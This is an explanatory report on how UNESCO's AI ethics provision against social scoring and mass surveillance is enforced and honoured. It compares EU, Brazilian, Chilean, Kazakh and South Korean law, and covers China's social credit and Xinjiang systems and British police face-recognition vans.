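Under UNESCO's provision, the scale of a search matters more than how long after recording it takes place. Searching an hour of footage from one street for a robber's face is hard to call mass surveillance, even though the software examines every passer-by. Reconstructing the movements of everyone in a city from a month of recordings is clearly mass surveillance. The same software can do both, and the text gives no guidance on the cases in between.

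### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, which is a significant gap because the likely offenders include police forces and welfare offices.

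National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems, including AI built into very large online platforms, so the AI Office would handle a social score run by such a platform. National authorities remain responsible for systems that the police provide for their own use.

Enforcement of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act has barely started. The European Commission reported in May 2026 that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August, that countries were still designating their authorities, and that there was little practical experience with the bans. It had examined 3,791 AI incidents reported worldwide between January 2024 and May 2025. Some, including cases of real-time biometric identification, appeared to fall under Article 5, but for others the Commission had too little information to tell.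 As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5.

UNESCO's text has no equivalent to these fines, and no court has the job of deciding what its provision means.

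## Checking what states have done

Anyone who wants to know whether a state has honoured the provision therefore has to look for evidence in several places:

1. whether the state has reported to UNESCO on the Recommendation
2. whether it has completed a readiness assessment, UNESCO's review of how prepared a country is to carry out the text
3. whether its law prohibits social scoring or mass surveillance
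4. whether its authorities keep to the provision in practice

The last question is the hardest to answer. It also matters most, because a state can do well on the other three and still use AI to scan crowds.

### Reports to UNESCO

Before the drafting began, UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* explained that member states would send periodic reports, generally every four years. The Recommendation was adopted in November 2021, so the first reports would be due in about 2025. A report shows that someone in the government has dealt with the Recommendation, but it is weak evidence of anything else. Each state describes its own record, and a government that scores its citizens is unlikely to describe the practice as social scoring.

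Reporting on the open science recommendation, which the General Conference adopted at the same session, gives some idea of how many states respond. According to Japan's National Diet Library, 77 countries (about two in five member states) reported on that text, and UNESCO published a consolidated report in 2025. No comparable report on AI is readily available, so it is unclear how many states have reported on the AI Recommendation or whether any mentioned the provision.

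### Russia's objection to monitoring

Russia wanted UNESCO to have a smaller role in checking what states had done. In June 2021, UNESCO's rapporteur recorded, Russia objected to the paragraphs on the readiness assessment, the ethical impact assessment and monitoring. It wanted UNESCO to offer both assessments only "upon request", and argued that the monitoring section put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it said was not UNESCO's job. It also thought it was premature to have such a long section on such a new subject. The chairperson refused to open the text to new amendments, so Russia reserved its position.

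Many delegations replied that UNESCO regularly develops such methods. They also pointed out that consultations between the sessions had already added the words "interested Member States" to paragraph 49, on the readiness assessment. Russia therefore had much of what it wanted. UNESCO reviews only countries that agree to a review, so a government with something to hide can decline without breaking any rule.

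### The readiness assessment

UNESCO launched both assessments in Prague in December 2022. In a readiness assessment, an independent consultant or research organisation works through a long questionnaire with a national team, which ideally includes officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) groups the questions into five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. The team produces a country report and a plan for the government. UNESCO stresses that it does not want to rank countries.

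None of the questions is about social scoring or mass surveillance. They cover topics such as broadband speed and the number of Kaggle grandmasters (top-ranked competitors on a website for data scientists) per head. The closest is question 1.3, which is about whether the government informs people about AI systems that "profile or make decisions about them" in public services. A government that told benefit claimants it was scoring them could truthfully answer yes, even if it scored every one.

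Questions about data protection law and binding AI rules might still reveal a relevant ban, and UNESCO encourages teams to add information that the questionnaire does not request. But each team decides whether to look into police cameras. The published assessments include UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) and the Indian report described in CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact* (2026). Either team could have answered every question without mentioning the provision, so the existence of these reports does not show whether Bangladesh or India complies with it.

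The number of countries using the readiness assessment is also uncertain. UNESCO reported that in 2024 it was helping 60 member states bring the Recommendation's principles into their laws and policies, but some of that help may not have involved the assessment. An undated page on indicelatam.cl, the website of a Latin American AI index, puts the number at about 50, including 14 in Latin America. Chile was the first to finish and publish its report. The total for 2026 is probably higher, since countries were still joining. Kazakhstan started in May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

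### The ethical impact assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) examines one AI system at a time and includes questions about the provision. It is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, but developers can use it too. Question 2.3.1 asks whether the system is "intended to be used for social scoring", whether other people could adapt it for that purpose, and what safeguards would prevent this. Question 2.3.2 asks the same about mass surveillance.

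The questions about adaptation go further than the provision, which covers only purpose. A railway company buying cameras to count passengers would have to consider from the start that a software update might let the police identify those passengers. UNESCO also wants the team to review its answers regularly once the system is in use, when such an update might arrive.

The arrangement of the questions fits the absolute reading of the provision better than the qualified one. Officials should establish that the Recommendation does not prohibit their project before they start the detailed assessment, and UNESCO lists the bar on the two purposes separately from the need to show that AI is a proportionate choice. This is not an official interpretation, however, since the document states that its opinions are those of its authors and not necessarily UNESCO's.

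The assessment has weaknesses as a check on states. Its questions do not define social scoring or mass surveillance, and the officials who answer them may be the ones who want the system. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the results but does not require it. If a police force published an assessment of its cameras, outsiders would learn a good deal about that system but nothing about cameras run by an intelligence service.

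### Prohibitions outside the EU

A ban in national law is stronger evidence than a completed questionnaire, because it binds the authorities and courts may be able to enforce it. Brazil, Chile, Kazakhstan and South Korea have taken quite different approaches.

| Law or bill | Stage | Social scoring | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, bill 2338/2023 | Senate passed it in December 2024; then went to the Chamber of Deputies | Banned for public authorities | Real-time remote biometric identification banned in public places, with broad exceptions |
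| Chile, AI bill | Government introduced it in May 2024; Chamber of Deputies passed it in October 2025; then went to the Senate | Banned | Real-time remote biometric identification banned in public places, with an exception for public security |
| Kazakhstan, AI law | Signed in November 2025; in force since January 2026 | Banned, in terms close to the EU's | No general ban on mass surveillance |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Not banned | Not banned; biometric analysis for criminal investigations counts as "high-impact" |

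The table describes Brazil's bill as the Senate passed it and Chile's as the government introduced it. The second chamber can amend either one.

Brazil's ban on social scoring is narrower than UNESCO's provision. It applies only when a public authority uses a universal score to decide who gets goods, services or public benefits, and only if that use is illegitimate or disproportionate. A company could therefore score its customers. The ban in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 was also limited to public authorities, and the jurists who drafted the Brazilian bill in 2022 had studied that proposal. Brazil would allow more uses of cameras than the EU does. One of its exceptions covers executing arrest warrants, so the police could check a crowd for anyone with an outstanding warrant, however minor the offence.

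Chile provides the strongest evidence of UNESCO's influence. It completed the readiness assessment before its government introduced the bill, and the government cited the Recommendation when introducing it. However, the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, as the EU AI Act does, and its list of banned practices closely resembles Article 5 of that Act. The readiness questionnaire is very unlikely to be the source of the list because it doesn't mention social scoring or mass surveillance. The most likely explanation is that UNESCO helped persuade Chile to legislate and the wording came from the EU.

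Kazakhstan enacted its law six months before it began its readiness assessment, so the assessment cannot have led to the ban. The law's wording suggests that the EU was the model.

South Korea chose not to include a list of prohibited practices in its AI law, although civil society groups had asked for one. Companies that provide high-impact systems have to manage risks, explain results and keep a human in charge. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The law mentions neither UNESCO nor the EU. South Korea has therefore not turned UNESCO's provision into law, though this doesn't prove that its authorities carry out social scoring or mass surveillance.

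None of the four texts bans mass surveillance as such. Where they restrict it, they restrict a technique, as the EU does.

### China's social credit system

China's social credit system is a loose collection of databases, blacklists and local experiments, much of it low-tech, as Vincent Brussee, then a researcher at the German institute MERICS, explained in *China's social credit score – untangling myth from reality* (2022). Most of it is about companies and whether they obey regulations. There is no single AI-generated score for every citizen, although foreign accounts often describe one.

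The part of China's social credit system with the harshest effects on individuals is a list of people who have failed to obey court judgments, usually by not paying a debt they could afford. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. According to China's Supreme People's Court, courts made about 2.46 million new entries in 2024 and removed about 2.82 million. New entries fell for the first time in a decade. In March 2025, the Communist Party and the government issued 23 measures to develop the wider system further.

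Some cities did try general scores. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points, gained more for good deeds such as volunteering and lost them for offences such as traffic violations. This is social scoring in the ordinary sense, but officials recorded many of the points by hand, so the scheme was closer to manual record-keeping than to an AI system.

Most of the social credit system therefore seems to fall outside UNESCO's provision, either because it does not score people or because it does not use AI. So it is the wrong example to cite as China's clearest breach of the provision, though the blacklist raises human rights questions of its own.

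### China's cameras

The camera networks are a much stronger example. Comparitech, whose count of heavily surveilled cities featured in reports on the Recommendation's launch, has since estimated that China has about 700 million cameras, or one for every two people. The estimate is rough and includes cameras without face recognition. Other evidence is needed to show how the authorities use the cameras.

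The most detailed evidence comes from Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to a regional surveillance platform. The platform combined data from sources including cameras, checkpoints and phones, and flagged people for investigation. Officials treated behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door as suspicious. The authorities detained some of the people flagged.

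This system breaches the provision whether it is read as absolute or qualified. It monitored a whole population, and no principle of proportionality could justify detaining someone over an electricity bill. It arguably also amounted to social scoring, since it classified people by their behaviour and exposed them to worse treatment. However, the app dates from 2017 and 2018, and independent researchers can rarely work in Xinjiang, so it is hard to know how much of the platform is unchanged.

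China has tightened its rules on face recognition since then. Under measures in force since June 2025, organisations must generally offer people another way to prove their identity, and must register with the authorities once they hold the facial data of 100,000 people. The measures mostly protect people from shops, employers and property managers. Cameras that identify people in public places are lawful if they are necessary for public security, so the police can still use them for the purpose that matters most for UNESCO's provision.

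### British police and live face recognition

In the United Kingdom, the police have made live face recognition a routine tool. The cameras, often mounted on a van, compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police published figures for the year to September 2025:

- 203 deployments
- about 3.1 million faces scanned
- 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false
- 962 arrests

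The police scanned about 3,300 faces for each arrest. About one alert in 200 was wrong, which is a low rate, but eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias with any confidence.

In January 2026 the UK government announced that the number of live face recognition vans available to police forces in England and Wales would rise from 10 to 50. A month earlier it had opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for the technology. At that point no statute dealt specifically with live face recognition, and the police relied on their common-law powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law.

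On the absolute reading, these deployments breach the provision. The police have a better case on the qualified reading, because they announce deployments, delete the facial data of people who do not match almost immediately, and catch some people wanted for serious offences. But the legal basis is thin and the watchlists can be long. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Forces have since rewritten their policies, so the judgment does not decide whether current deployments are lawful.

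British practice is far less oppressive than what Human Rights Watch found in Xinjiang. People in London can read the published figures, campaign against the police's facial recognition vans and take the police to court. But the provision's wording does not distinguish between democracies and other states, so a British minister who cited it against China would have to explain Britain's own use of the vans.

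### Who has used the provision

Critics alleged hypocrisy as soon as the Recommendation was adopted. IPS pointed out that some of the states that backed the text used surveillance against minorities and dissidents, including writers and artists. The South China Morning Post noted that the text encouraged "quite the opposite" of what China was doing with AI. UNESCO officials admitted to "difficult conversations" during the negotiations.

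The usual reply is that a shared norm is useful even if some of its supporters ignore it, because courts, legislators and campaigners can cite it. UNESCO promotes the provision as such a norm. A UNESCO brochure (2023) calls it a "breakthrough provision" and the first of its kind in an international instrument of this type.

There is some evidence that governments and courts cite UNESCO's Recommendation, but mostly as a whole. Chile's government cited it in support of its AI bill. Colombia's Constitutional Court drew on it in judgment T-323 of 2024, a case about a judge who had consulted ChatGPT while deciding a claim over a child's medical care. Neither example depended on the sentence about social scoring and mass surveillance. The clearest direct use of that sentence is still UNESCO's own ethical impact assessment, and no court or parliament has been shown to have relied on the sentence.

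Lawyers have good reason not to rely on UNESCO's provision, since binding law usually serves them better. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a protester. The police appear to have used face recognition to identify him from images online and then to find him in the metro. The court held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression under the European Convention, and UNESCO's provision would have added little to that ruling.

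The provision could be more useful where no such treaty applies, or where legislators are still deciding what to ban. For example, a Brazilian deputy who wanted to remove the exception for arrest warrants could point out that Brazil has already backed a text without that exception. In China, where courts do not act independently of the Communist Party, the provision is mainly useful to critics abroad.
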